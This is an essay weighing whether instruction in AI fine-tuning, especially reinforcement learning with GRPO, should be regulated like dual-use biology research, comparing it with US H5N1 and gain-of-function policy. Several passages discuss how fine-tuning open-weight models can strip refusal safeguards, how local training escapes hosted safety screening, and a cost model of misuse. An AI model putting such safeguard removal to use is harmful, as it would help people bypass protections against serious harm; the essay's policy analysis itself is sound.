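# Should teaching people to fine-tune AI models be governed like dual-use technical knowledge?

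## What reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is and how it is taught

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller task or dataset. A hospital can use it to adapt a general language model to clinical notes, and speakers of a minority language can use it to make a model write their language properly. People can also use it to remove a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with serious harm. Textbooks and online courses, some of them free, now teach fine-tuning, including the form that uses reinforcement learning (RL), to anyone with a moderate background in programming.

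Whether to govern the teaching of fine-tuning is a question about dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and dangerous ends. Governments place special rules on some life-science research because its results could readily be misused. Fine-tuning lessons might deserve similar treatment, or they might deserve none, either because open teaching does more good than harm or because models and the companies that serve them are better targets for regulation. No law or published proposal appears to single out fine-tuning lessons, so anyone making the case for restriction has to draw on arguments about related issues, mainly how accessible fine-tuning has become and what researchers ought to publish.

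The question would hardly arise if every model stayed on its developer's servers. Many models do stay there. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company keeps the parameters, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine what the model writes. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. One recent example is Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines Lab, a startup founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati. Ghaffary (2026) reported its release in July 2026. The company concedes that Inkling is not the strongest model available. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026), it is betting that businesses care less about having the smartest general model than about having one they can make their own. A company with that strategy needs customers who know how to fine-tune,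 which is one reason so much of the teaching comes from firms.

A downloaded model also comes without any filter that runs on the developer's servers. It still has its trained tendency to refuse certain requests, but that tendency is stored in the same parameters as the rest of its learned behavior, so anyone who can change the parameters can try to change it.

### Imitation and reward

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies example answers and the model learns to imitate them. According to Lambert's *Course Prereqs*, the model still learns to predict the next word or word fragment, as it did in its original training, but only the predictions for the answer count towards its error. The question provides context.

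In RL fine-tuning, the model produces several answers, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored high, so nobody has to write example answers for the model to imitate. The grader is software. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documentation lists the usual types: a text comparison that returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, a second language model with a scoring prompt, custom code, or an arithmetic combination of these. The approach suits tasks where recognizing a good answer is easier than writing one. For example, a computer program either passes its tests or fails them, regardless of how it was written.

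RL can also work with little data, because the model generates most of its own training material. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide advises starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. Nathan Lambert, then a researcher training open models at the institute Ai2, wrote Interconnects' *OpenAI's Reinforcement Finetuning and RL for the masses* when OpenAI announced its RL service in December 2024. He said that supervised fine-tuning usually passes over its data once or twice, while RL may pass over the same few data points hundreds or thousands of times.

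### Group relative policy optimization, step by step

Nearly all current teaching includes an RL method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in its paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model alongside the one being fine-tuned to estimate how well an answer is likely to score. The second model is typically about as large as the first, so it adds heavily to the memory and computing needed. GRPO removes the second model and compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same question. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes GRPO's popularity to this efficiency and to the success of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek's later reasoning model.

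A round of GRPO begins with a question, for which the model samples a group of *G* answers. The grader then gives each answer a reward, *r*. The third step turns each reward into an advantage, *A*, which measures how much better or worse the answer is than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The training program adjusts the model's parameters to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The cycle then repeats with new answers from the changed model.

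The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Yamani, in *Advanced Understanding of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in DeepSeekMath*, a chapter of a free course from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, uses the problem 2 + 2 × 6. Suppose that a model answers it four times and gives 14, 16, 10 and 14. The correct answer is 14, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Their mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are therefore +1, −1, −1 and +1, and the update makes the two correct answers more likely and the two wrong ones less likely. (Yamani's code prints ±0.87 for the same pattern of rewards, because it uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by three rather than four. The difference does not affect the direction of the update.)

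Two restraints keep the update small. The first is clipping. If the new model gives an answer a probability of 0.7 where the old one gave it 0.5, the ratio is 1.4, but Yamani's limit of 20% caps it at 1.2 in the formula, so raising the probability further has no further benefit in that step. The second is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself. The person running the training can loosen both, and *Reasoning Curriculum* omits the drift penalty to encourage exploration.

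*DeepSeekMath* also shows what the method can achieve. DeepSeek's researchers took a model with seven billion parameters, used supervised learning to fine-tune it on 776,000 mathematics examples, and then applied GRPO to about 144,000 questions, sampling 64 answers to each. The RL stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, from 82.9% to 88.2%. Scores also rose on Chinese-language tests that were not used in the RL stage. These gains are useful but modest, and they followed a large supervised stage.

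The formula also shows that the method can only amplify what a model already does some of the time. If only one of the four answers had been correct, its advantage would have been about +1.73, with −0.58 for each of the others, so the method strongly reinforces a rare success. If all four had been wrong, every reward would have equaled the mean and there would have been nothing to strengthen. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* explains that the standard deviation measures disagreement among the sampled answers and falls to zero when they all agree. *Reasoning Curriculum* therefore discards any group that lacks at least one right and one wrong answer. OpenAI's guide tells users that a model with a 0% success rate at a task cannot improve at it through RL alone. A trainer can work around this limit by first using supervised examples to raise the success rate above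 zero, or by writing a grader that gives partial credit.

The formula does not specify what the reward measures. If someone reverses the grader in the example, so that wrong sums earn 1 and correct sums earn 0, the advantages become −1, +1, +1 and −1, and the same code trains the model to get its sums wrong. A grader could equally reward short answers, or answers in Welsh. OpenAI tells its customers, "The grader encodes whatever you care about." GRPO therefore has no dangerous part that a teacher could leave out to make a lesson safe. The grader, the questions and the starting model determine the purpose of a training run, and the student supplies all three after the lesson.

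### Removing refusals and adding capability

Fine-tuning can remove refusals, so that a model answers requests it would otherwise decline, and it can also add capability, which improves the answers themselves. Public discussion often confuses these two effects.

A model that its developer has trained to decline legal questions may still know tenancy law well, and removing the refusal gives access to that knowledge. A small model that cannot solve competition problems lacks the ability itself, so improving it takes suitable problems and a grader that can tell a right solution from a wrong one. In arithmetic, the grader is a line of code. In a field where only an expert or a laboratory can check an answer, the grader may be the hardest thing to obtain. OpenAI also warns that a task may be too ambiguous for RL if qualified experts working independently do not reach the same answer.

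Standard supervised fine-tuning and RL fine-tuning can each change a model's skills or its behaviour. Supervised examples can teach new skills, and a grader can reward a manner of speaking as easily as a correct result. Lambert's post of December 2024 describes RL fine-tuning as focused on performance and standard fine-tuning as focused on behaviour, which seems a fair description of what developers usually want from each. The term "safeguard removal" covers any change after which a model no longer refuses harmful requests, whether or not it has become more capable, so an experiment that shows refusals disappearing is not evidence of added skill.

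### Who teaches it

The most prominent course for working programmers is *Fine-tuning & RL for LLMs*, which the online education company DeepLearning.AI made with the chipmaker AMD. Sharon Zhou, AMD's vice president of AI, teaches it in five modules with 43 videos and six graded assignments. The course's *Quick Guide & Tips* page lists it as intermediate and 6 hours 10 minutes long. The stated audience includes software engineers, students and product managers, and the recommended background is strong familiarity with Python and a basic understanding of how language models work. One eight-minute video covers both PPO and GRPO, and is followed by a quiz and an hour of graded coding. The syllabus also covers safety, teaching students to detect reward hacking (a model earning a high score without doing the intended task) and to test their models by attacking them.

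*Post-training of LLMs*, a shorter course taught by Banghua Zhu, covers supervised fine-tuning, RL and a third method in 1 hour 16 minutes. Students download a model and train it themselves, partly to make it better at mathematics.

Lambert's own textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes deeper. It began as a website in 2024 and is available in print and free online. Readers have translated it unofficially into simplified Chinese. According to Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, the book comes with a 12-hour video course and a simple code base with exercises, and suits someone with a bachelor's degree in computer science. In *Post-training course*, Lambert (2026) aims the lectures at students early in a master's or doctoral programme. The optional refresher assumes introductory machine learning and some fluency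 in PyTorch, the field's standard programming library, but no earlier study of RL.

Two of Lambert's remarks bear on how much such teaching matters. Lambert says he started the website to document methods that researchers were already using widely but that he could not find explained online. At least in those cases, the teaching added to what was publicly available. Lambert also tells prospective students, "With AI agents, all the material is very accessible." If that is right, a determined learner needs less background than the stated prerequisites suggest and can turn to AI agents as well as human-taught courses. This is one teacher's impression, though, not a measurement of what students can do afterwards.

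Companies also teach the method in their product manuals. OpenAI's guide includes a complete example, from writing the grader to starting the job, of training a model to answer questions about a fictional firm's security policy. Microsoft (2026) published a guide in April on designing graders, preparing data and avoiding common mistakes. These manuals accompany hosted services, which supply the computers and handle the engineering, so the customer provides only the data and the grader.

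Not all of these services still accept new customers. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service. Under its published timetable, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and the remaining customers cannot start new jobs after January 6, 2027. The only model OpenAI offered for RL, o4-mini, was also scheduled to be shut off in 2026, as a developer pointed out in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. In mid-2026, Microsoft still listed o4-mini as generally available for RL and offered GPT-5 by invitation only.

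Services built around open-weight models have been expanding. In February 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, extended RL fine-tuning on its Bedrock platform to open-weight models from OpenAI and the Qwen family. In *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models...* (2026), AWS promised better accuracy "without requiring deep machine learning expertise". A month later, it announced a similar expansion on a second platform in *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026). AWS was still documenting the Bedrock service in August, in *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*.

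Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker service has been generally available since December 12, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The customer writes a simple script for one processor, and Tinker spreads the work across many. According to BGR's *Tinker Is Thinking Machines Lab's First AI Product*, published during an earlier trial with a waiting list, customers would be able to download the finished model and run it on their own hardware.

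The shift matters for oversight because OpenAI automatically screened every training file for safety before a job could proceed, whereas no such check applies when someone trains an open-weight model on their own machine. Companies that run hosted services decide what to check.

### A scale of instruction

Instruction, then, covers any material that teaches fine-tuning, and it ranges too widely for a single verdict. It helps to place it on a scale from the general to the specific:

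1. General theory explains how and why the methods work. The *DeepSeekMath* paper belongs here, as do the mathematical chapters of Lambert's book.
2. A course with code adds a program that students can run, normally on a harmless task such as arithmetic.
3. Help with a particular training run is advice fitted to one person's model, data and grader, for example on why the reward has stopped rising.
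4. Directions for removing safeguards tell the reader how to make a model stop refusing.

Teaching along this scale differs partly in how much work it leaves to the student and partly in what the teacher can know. A textbook writer doesn't know what behavior readers will reward. Someone who helps with a particular run can usually see the grader and the data, and can often tell the purpose from them. Directions for removing safeguards have an obvious purpose, though it may be defensive, as when researchers publish a weakness so that developers can fix it.

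The boundaries are blurry. A course with code becomes closer to individual help when a student pastes the exercise into an AI assistant and asks how to adapt it, where no human teacher sees the grader.

The scale does not cover finished modified models. Someone who uploads a model already trained not to refuse requests has distributed a product, and the people who download it need to know how to run a model but not how to train one. A rule that covered only lessons would not apply to that upload.

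## How governments handle dangerous knowledge in biology

The life sciences are the obvious model for governing a dual-use skill, because most of their dangerous knowledge arises in the open. The United States classifies most of its nuclear weapons research, as Holtcamp (2012) notes in *One Study, Two Paths*, so few people outside government have to decide whether to publish it. Biologists normally publish their work, and for more than twenty years US officials, scientists and journal editors have argued over the few cases in which perhaps they should not. The resulting rules apply to experiments, research funding and, increasingly, physical materials.

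### The 2004 report and its advisory board

In 2004, a US National Research Council committee shaped the debate with its report *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee found that existing rules on genetic engineering might protect laboratory workers and their surroundings from dangerous organisms but did not address the misuse of knowledge. No national or international body had the authority to assess, before an experiment took place, whether its potential for misuse outweighed its benefits.

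The committee proposed to fill this gap with review in stages. It named seven classes of "experiments of concern", including those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen spread more easily or help it evade detection. Anyone planning such an experiment would tell their institution's biosafety committee, which several hundred institutions already had. Hard cases would go to a national committee and possibly to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The proposal called for review at the planning stage because, by the time a manuscript reaches a journal, much of its content may have spread through conference talks and conversations between colleagues.

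For publication, the committee preferred self-governance by scientists and journals to government regulation. It endorsed a 1985 Reagan administration directive to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible and to classify whatever must stay secret. It opposed an intermediate category of "sensitive but unclassified" information. It argued that vague categories would scare scientists away from research on defenses against biological weapons, which at the time seemed a greater danger than the occasional publication of a harmful result.

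The committee first recommended that professional societies teach scientists how others might misuse their work and what they could reasonably do about it. This made teaching part of the remedy, but the teaching was about responsibility, so the recommendation doesn't settle whether a dangerous technique belongs in an open course. In the same document, which shaped American dual-use policy, the committee warned that limits adopted in the United States alone would give little protection, because people all over the world already had the relevant expertise.

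The US government chartered the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in March 2004, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research*. Its members had security clearances and could advise on particular manuscripts, but had no legal power to block publication. The board ruled on only two cases in its first decade (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye, *Restricted Science*, 2014). In 2005 it quickly supported publishing the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus, without much public debate, but the second case was far more contentious.

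### Two bird-flu papers

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Two teams then produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers commonly use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted its paper to *Nature*.

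In December 2011 the NSABB unanimously advised the journals to publish both papers without the details needed to repeat the work. The board still saw value in the research. As it later explained in its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the work had shown that H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals, which scientists had not known before. Redaction was meant to give public-health officials this warning while keeping the method from people who might misuse it. Researchers with a legitimate need would receive the missing parts privately.

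The journals and both teams agreed, though nobody could have forced them to. *Science* agreed on the condition that the government produce a written plan for getting the details to all responsible scientists who asked for them as part of their work. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in this line of research, but the pause lasted about a year.

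The board soon reversed its advice. In February the World Health Organization held a meeting in Geneva, where the authors presented unpublished data and clarified their results. There, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. The authors revised their manuscripts, and the US government asked the board to review them again. On March 30 the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 in favor of communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper.

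CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) summarized the board's decision as a recommendation to publish both studies in full, but the board's own wording put conditions on the second paper. The board wanted scientific clarifications first, and it wanted the paper to leave out any additional information that would allow someone to construct a virus both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between mammals.

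The majority reasoned that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, because the mutations did not appear to produce a virus with both of those properties. New information also suggested that knowing the mutations might help health officials monitor the virus in birds and other animals. The majority also feared that other countries would think the United States was withholding information useful to public health, which could damage cooperation against a future pandemic.

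The six dissenters looked at the same data and thought Fouchier's altered viruses were as dangerous as the original strain, which would make the paper immediately useful for harm. They also doubted the benefits, since existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. The dispute was therefore largely factual, about what a reader could do with two particular papers. The eighteen voting members still split two to one after questioning the authors and reviewing security information.

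### Why redaction failed

A new reading of the data was only part of the explanation. Ken Berns, a member of the board, told Holtcamp that "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". No good international mechanism existed for passing the details to people who needed them, and no agency was willing to take on the job. According to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, no authority was both able and willing to decide who could see the full text because one laboratory was Dutch and one of the journals was international.

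American law made matters worse. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, the 1985 directive treats research as either open or classified unless the government invokes export controls. Classifying the H5N1 research was impractical because the scientists had worked in ordinary, unclassified laboratories. *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits of the Synthesis*, an analysis of a later controversy over horsepox, explains that when research information is kept out of the open literature, an American may need an export license to share it with someone abroad, or even to describe it to them. Export controls would therefore have cut off the foreign health agencies that the board most wanted to inform about H5N1.

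The plan collapsed within four months because nobody could run the list of approved readers. Conditions were about as favorable as they could be, with only two manuscripts, two cooperative journals and two known teams, all willing to wait. The failure doesn't show that withholding part of a scientific paper is always impossible, because the United States had not built a system for doing it. Both the majority and the minority on the board called for one.

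The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2012) described more forceful options for Congress, including a federal license for researchers who wanted to perform such experiments or see the results. This is the closest thing in the history of biology policy to a license for knowledge. Later policies relied on research funding instead.

### Funding rules from 2012 to 2024

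The White House issued the first of these policies on March 29, 2012, while the board was still meeting. It covered dual-use research of concern, meaning life-science research that could produce knowledge, products or technologies that others could *directly* misapply to cause serious harm. Federal agencies had to check the projects they funded against a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and a list of seven effects, such as making an agent more transmissible. A project counted as research of concern only if it matched both lists and met the definition. If the researchers could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could classify the work, withhold funding or ask them to redact their publications voluntarily.

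The word "directly" excludes much science from the system. In 1943 a botany student, Arthur Galston, published a thesis on chemicals that make plants flower sooner. Military researchers later used his findings to develop Agent Orange, the defoliant that the United States sprayed in Vietnam. Holtcamp observes that reviewers would probably not have flagged the thesis, because Galston did not discuss military uses. A rule broad enough to cover it would also have covered much of plant science.

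A narrow rule also takes little work to apply. One group of NIH investigators screened 3,444 annual progress summaries and flagged 2.9% as having dual-use potential. Another group screened 734 research registrations and initially flagged 1.6% as possible research of concern, but on closer inspection found none that anyone could readily use to harm the public. The 2004 committee had relied on journals, but most were unprepared. Of 155 life-science journals that answered a survey, 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts.

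The US government later added stricter rules for research that might cause a pandemic. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces these rules to a framework that the US health department adopted in 2013. The framework defined which experiments needed extra scrutiny, set principles that each had to satisfy, and required a review by officials above the agency that wanted to fund the work. Epstein considers the most important principle to be that researchers should not create a pathogen unless something similar could plausibly arise in nature. If nothing similar could, the experiment would be the only likely source of the disease it was meant to guard against.

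In 2014 a separate policy set out how universities and other institutions should oversee dual-use research. That October, after a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for certain experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The health department ended its part of the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review framework. It reviewed only four proposals under that framework in seven years.

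Four is surprisingly few, given that 63 of 361 respondents in a survey of biosafety professionals said their institutions did research of the kind the framework covered. Epstein suggests that many respondents may have misunderstood the definition, or that most of the relevant research may have been escaping review. Both explanations point to the same weakness, which is that the system relied on scientists and institutions to recognize which of their own projects qualified.

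A 2024 policy tried to combine the earlier rules into one. It was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump rescinded it that month with an executive order that called for a replacement. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) describes a two-day workshop on the policy with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's goals but found the text ambiguous, with key terms undefined. One said that the people responsible for implementing it "literally don't know how to apply this". The workshop was by invitation, so the participants may not represent the whole profession, but they were the kind of people who would have had to implement the policy.

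These policies covered only federally funded research. An administration can attach conditions to its own grants, but it needs an act of Congress to control research that private companies and foundations fund themselves.

### The 2026 policy

The current U.S. rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), which the White House approved on July 20 and released on July 28. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Gain of function broadly means giving an organism new or stronger properties. The policy counts work with a biological agent as dangerous if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, and could seriously harm society. These outcomes closely resemble the seven effects in the 2012 policy, but the new policy drops the earlier one's fixed list of pathogens.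 It also bars federal funding for life-science research in countries of concern, or by people and institutions of concern in other foreign countries.

Research that only might lead to one of the seven outcomes can still receive funding after a review with several steps:

1. The lead researcher declares in writing whether the proposal meets either definition.
2. If it might, the researcher and a committee at the institution analyze the risks and benefits. They add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks if an agency is considering the proposal.
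3. The funding agency checks the declarations and sends possible cases to a single independent body that serves the whole government.
4. The independent body recommends a decision, within 90 days where practicable.

The independent body may also audit up to a quarter of the declarations in which researchers reported no concern. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose their current federal funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years. These checks respond to the weakness Epstein identified, although the grant applicant still makes the first judgment about whether the research raises concern.

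The policy is much more permissive about purely computational research. It does not prohibit scientists from using software to design novel biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. The restrictions begin when a proposal includes plans to make an agent that would meet one of the policy's definitions. The White House science office will convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where biology and AI meet. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the administration plans this monitoring but did not ban funding for biological research that uses AI.

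Officials have also tried to reassure scientists about publication. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a web page from the health department's preparedness office (ASPR) that introduces the policy, says the government does not mean to hinder scientists from carrying out or publishing basic or applied studies. The policy leaves journals to consider whether they want stricter review for such manuscripts. But it gives funders some influence over information. A plan for reducing risk can include warning publishers before submission, and funders can require other precautions as a condition of a grant. The policy's definition of serious harm to society also mentions an "information hazard", a risk that arises from spreading true information. An author who accepts public money may therefore have agreed to some limits before the experiment begins.

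The policy requires institutions that receive federal life-science funding to train their researchers every year on dangerous gain-of-function research and to keep records of who complies. Its text does not restrict lectures, textbooks or laboratory courses as such.

Early reactions echoed the complaints about the 2024 version. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who supported tighter regulation feared that vague wording would make it harder to tell which studies the government would fund. NIH told institutions in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until the new review body and NIH's own guidance were in place. The government had set deadlines of 90 days for the review body and 120 days for the guidance.

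### Controlling materials

Controls on materials can apply to people who need no grant, but funding conditions cannot. US laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required laboratories to register certain dangerous pathogens, barred some categories of people from possessing them, and set standards for physical security. These rules apply regardless of who funds the work, so Epstein suggests using them to cover privately funded experiments on potential pandemic pathogens.

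Synthetic DNA is the next candidate for regulation. Companies make it to order from sequences that customers send them. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, a June 2026 open letter that the Foundation for American Innovation helped organize, called on lawmakers to require checks on these orders. DNA companies and manufacturers of DNA-making machines would have to screen for sequences of concern and verify that customers are legitimate. The companies would also keep records so that investigators could trace a dangerous order that the checks missed, including one that looked harmless by itself.

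The letter starts from the fact that the knowledge is already public. Scientists published methods for reconstructing viruses from DNA more than two decades ago, and nobody can take them back. But anyone who wants to use them still has to obtain the DNA, and the seller can check the order. Many of the largest suppliers already screen orders, and the industry set up a consortium for voluntary screening in 2009. A legal requirement would extend screening to the companies that don't do it.

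NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories in the week of publication. They included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, executives of DNA manufacturers, and Nathan Lambert, who wrote the free textbook on RL fine-tuning. A person can consistently want DNA sellers to check their customers and want technical education to be open to everyone.

AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* describes several bills in Congress that would set rules for gene synthesis screening. California's legislature has considered its own rules. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, in The Scientist, favors a single federal standard because customers could easily get around differing state laws. It also calls for audits and penalties, arguing that a rule without them would in effect be voluntary.

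### Skills that are hard to write down

To turn a published paper into a biological weapon, a person needs tacit knowledge as well as materials. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words, and a methods section leaves much of it out. According to the horsepox analysis, methods sections usually describe the path the researchers followed rather than give a step-by-step recipe. These gaps make results hard for other scientists to reproduce, and they mean that a dangerous paper mainly helps people who already have experience.

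*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* quotes an account in which Jay Keasling, the director of a leading American center for synthetic biology, described how the need for tacit knowledge held back even the most skilled bioengineers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to use biological agents, and al-Qaeda is thought to have failed to obtain them. These failures fit this description, but such failures can have many causes, so they are only indirect evidence that missing laboratory skill was decisive.

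Researchers disagree about whether the obstacle will last. Synthetic biologists aim to make biology easier to engineer, which the account that quotes Keasling calls a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". If they succeed, written instructions will become more dangerous. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* challenges the usual policy narrative, in which biology is becoming accessible to people outside professional laboratories and the threat is growing as a result. It identifies five "myths" in that narrative. The open letter on DNA screening says AI systems might also supply the missing know-how, but its signatories call the evidence on present-day threats "genuinely mixed".

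### How fine-tuning compares

Biology and fine-tuning differ on each of the features that make the biological rules workable.

| Feature | Biology in the United States | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What is regulated | Defined experiments and certain pathogens | No rule aimed at lessons; the method is the same for harmless and harmful uses |
| Lever | Federal grants, backed by laws on dangerous materials | No comparable grant for most teachers or students to lose |
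| Number of actors | Research institutions and their suppliers | Anyone with a suitable computer, or money to rent one |
| Tacit skill | Substantial, and slow to acquire | Smaller, because a lesson can include a working program |
| Physical materials | Pathogens, synthetic DNA and laboratories | General-purpose computers and a model file that anyone can copy |

Reviewers in biology look at a particular experiment and ask what its results would allow others to do. A lesson on GRPO has no such result to examine, since the student chooses the grader, the questions and the model afterwards. Its closest counterpart in biology is a virology textbook or a university course in genetic engineering, and none of the policies since 2012 restricts ordinary teaching of that kind. Directions for removing a model's safeguards are closer to the details that the NSABB wanted to remove from the H5N1 papers.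 Applying US policy on dual-use biology literally to fine-tuning would therefore leave general courses alone and concentrate on a small number of projects with a foreseeable harmful use.

Even those projects might fall outside the 2026 policy if they stayed on a computer. Its funding ban allows software that designs novel biological agents if nobody of concern is involved and nobody plans to make a prohibited agent. A life scientist could therefore fine-tune a model on biological data under a federal grant without breaching the ban. The drafters evidently expect a later chance to intervene, when the work reaches a laboratory. Fine-tuning has no equivalent step between training a model and using it, at least when the harm happens on a computer, as in fraud or hacking.

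Grant conditions would also be hard to use to govern the teaching of fine-tuning. Universities comply with dual-use rules because they depend on federal grants, but much of the teaching of fine-tuning comes from companies that sell courses, chips or computing time, and losing a research grant would matter little to them. To reach these companies, a government would need a law that applied directly to the teaching, which would raise constitutional difficulties.

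The H5N1 plan failed in 2012 when no agency would agree to decide which flu researchers could read two papers, even though flu research is a small field whose members largely know one another. Fine-tuning courses are open to software engineers, students and product managers everywhere, and checking whether each of them had a legitimate need would be a far larger task.

The remaining two features, skill and materials, make fine-tuning lessons look more worrying. Students in a programming course can be given code that runs, while readers of a virology paper still need trained hands to use what they learn. Fine-tuning students do need some skill to choose suitable data and write a grader that measures the right thing, but they can practice cheaply and see quickly whether a run has worked. Fine-tuning also has no counterpart to the DNA supplier who can refuse a suspicious order. Once someone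 has downloaded an open-weight model, the main physical requirement is a computer of a kind that people use for many other purposes. Biology textbooks cause less concern partly because readers would still need skill and materials to do harm. Where those barriers are lower, instruction could make a larger difference to what a person can do.

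## The case for restricting fine-tuning instruction

Supporters of restriction can build on those lower barriers. At its strongest, their argument, pieced together from writing on open-weight models, biology and publication ethics, has five premises:

1. Some people want to cause mass harm.
2. A lack of skill or money stops some of them.
3. Wider instruction in fine-tuning lowers that barrier, because it helps more people turn an open-weight model into a harmful tool.
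4. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so withdrawing the model is not an option once the danger becomes clear.
5. The harm could be large enough to outweigh the benefits of open instruction, which are real but spread thinly over many people.

If all five are true, someone should limit at least some of the instruction.

Restriction could be justified even if few students are dangerous. Let Δp be the amount by which wider teaching raises the yearly probability of an attack, and H the harm the attack would do. Restriction is worthwhile when Δp × H exceeds the yearly benefits lost. Suppose an attack would kill 100,000 people. Teaching that raised its probability by one in 10,000 would cause an average of ten deaths a year, which is a lot to accept for convenient courses. If the increase were one in ten million, the average would be one death a century. These probabilities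 are invented, and the real one is much harder to estimate than the size of a possible attack.

### Cheaper fine-tuning and the number of attackers

*Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to making this argument. It examines research that makes fine-tuning more accessible, and distinguishes work that makes a training run cheaper from work that lets more people share its cost.

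Several techniques reduce the computing resources needed for fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, for example, reduced the number of parameters to train in GPT-3, a large OpenAI model, by a factor of about 10,000, apparently without hurting the results. Combining it with less precise storage of the parameters cut memory needs fifteenfold. People can also share the work by pooling their computers over the internet, or by each fine-tuning a copy of the same model for one skill and then merging the copies. Researchers have combined a copy trained on a language with a copy trained on a task to get a model that performs the task in that language.

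The main problem with shared costs is oversight. Scattered and possibly anonymous groups could produce so many capable models that no one could test them all for dangerous abilities, because thorough testing takes money and outside experts.

Cheaper fine-tuning has a more direct connection to misuse. Chan and colleagues consider small non-state groups that want to carry out a chemical attack. Each group expects some benefit *b* and some cost *c* from an attack, and it attacks only if *b* is greater than *c*. Cheaper fine-tuning doesn't change the benefit, but it lowers the cost by some amount δ, because a fine-tuned model could coach the groups through parts of the work. This raises every group's net benefit from an attack. Groups whose *b* lies between *c* − δ and *c* now find an attack worthwhile, though most groups still do nothing.

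Governments can use cheaper fine-tuning too, and if it helped them catch or deter attackers, *c* might rise again. Chan and colleagues doubt that it would help enough. To punish an attacker, a state has to identify who was responsible, and they think the usual obstacle is a lack of sensors in the right places, not a lack of software to process the data. Jurisdiction is also an obstacle when an attack crosses a border, and a better model doesn't remove either one.

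Chan and colleagues discuss research that makes fine-tuning accessible, and they suggest technical remedies, such as building models that resist harmful fine-tuning or removing dangerous knowledge from them. They do not propose limits on teaching, but their reasoning also applies to instruction. A good lesson reduces *c* by saving a student time and mistakes, just as a better algorithm reduces it by saving computing.

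Their remarks on expertise complicate the extension. They name gathering suitable data and writing the training code as the two main skill barriers. They expect the coding barrier to be "relatively insignificant" because tutorials and open-source tools are so plentiful. This supports the premise that teaching lowers barriers, but it also suggests that teaching had already had most of this effect by 2023. One more course would then add little, and a restriction would have to remove existing tutorials to have much effect. The data barrier varies by field, and a general course does little to lower it.

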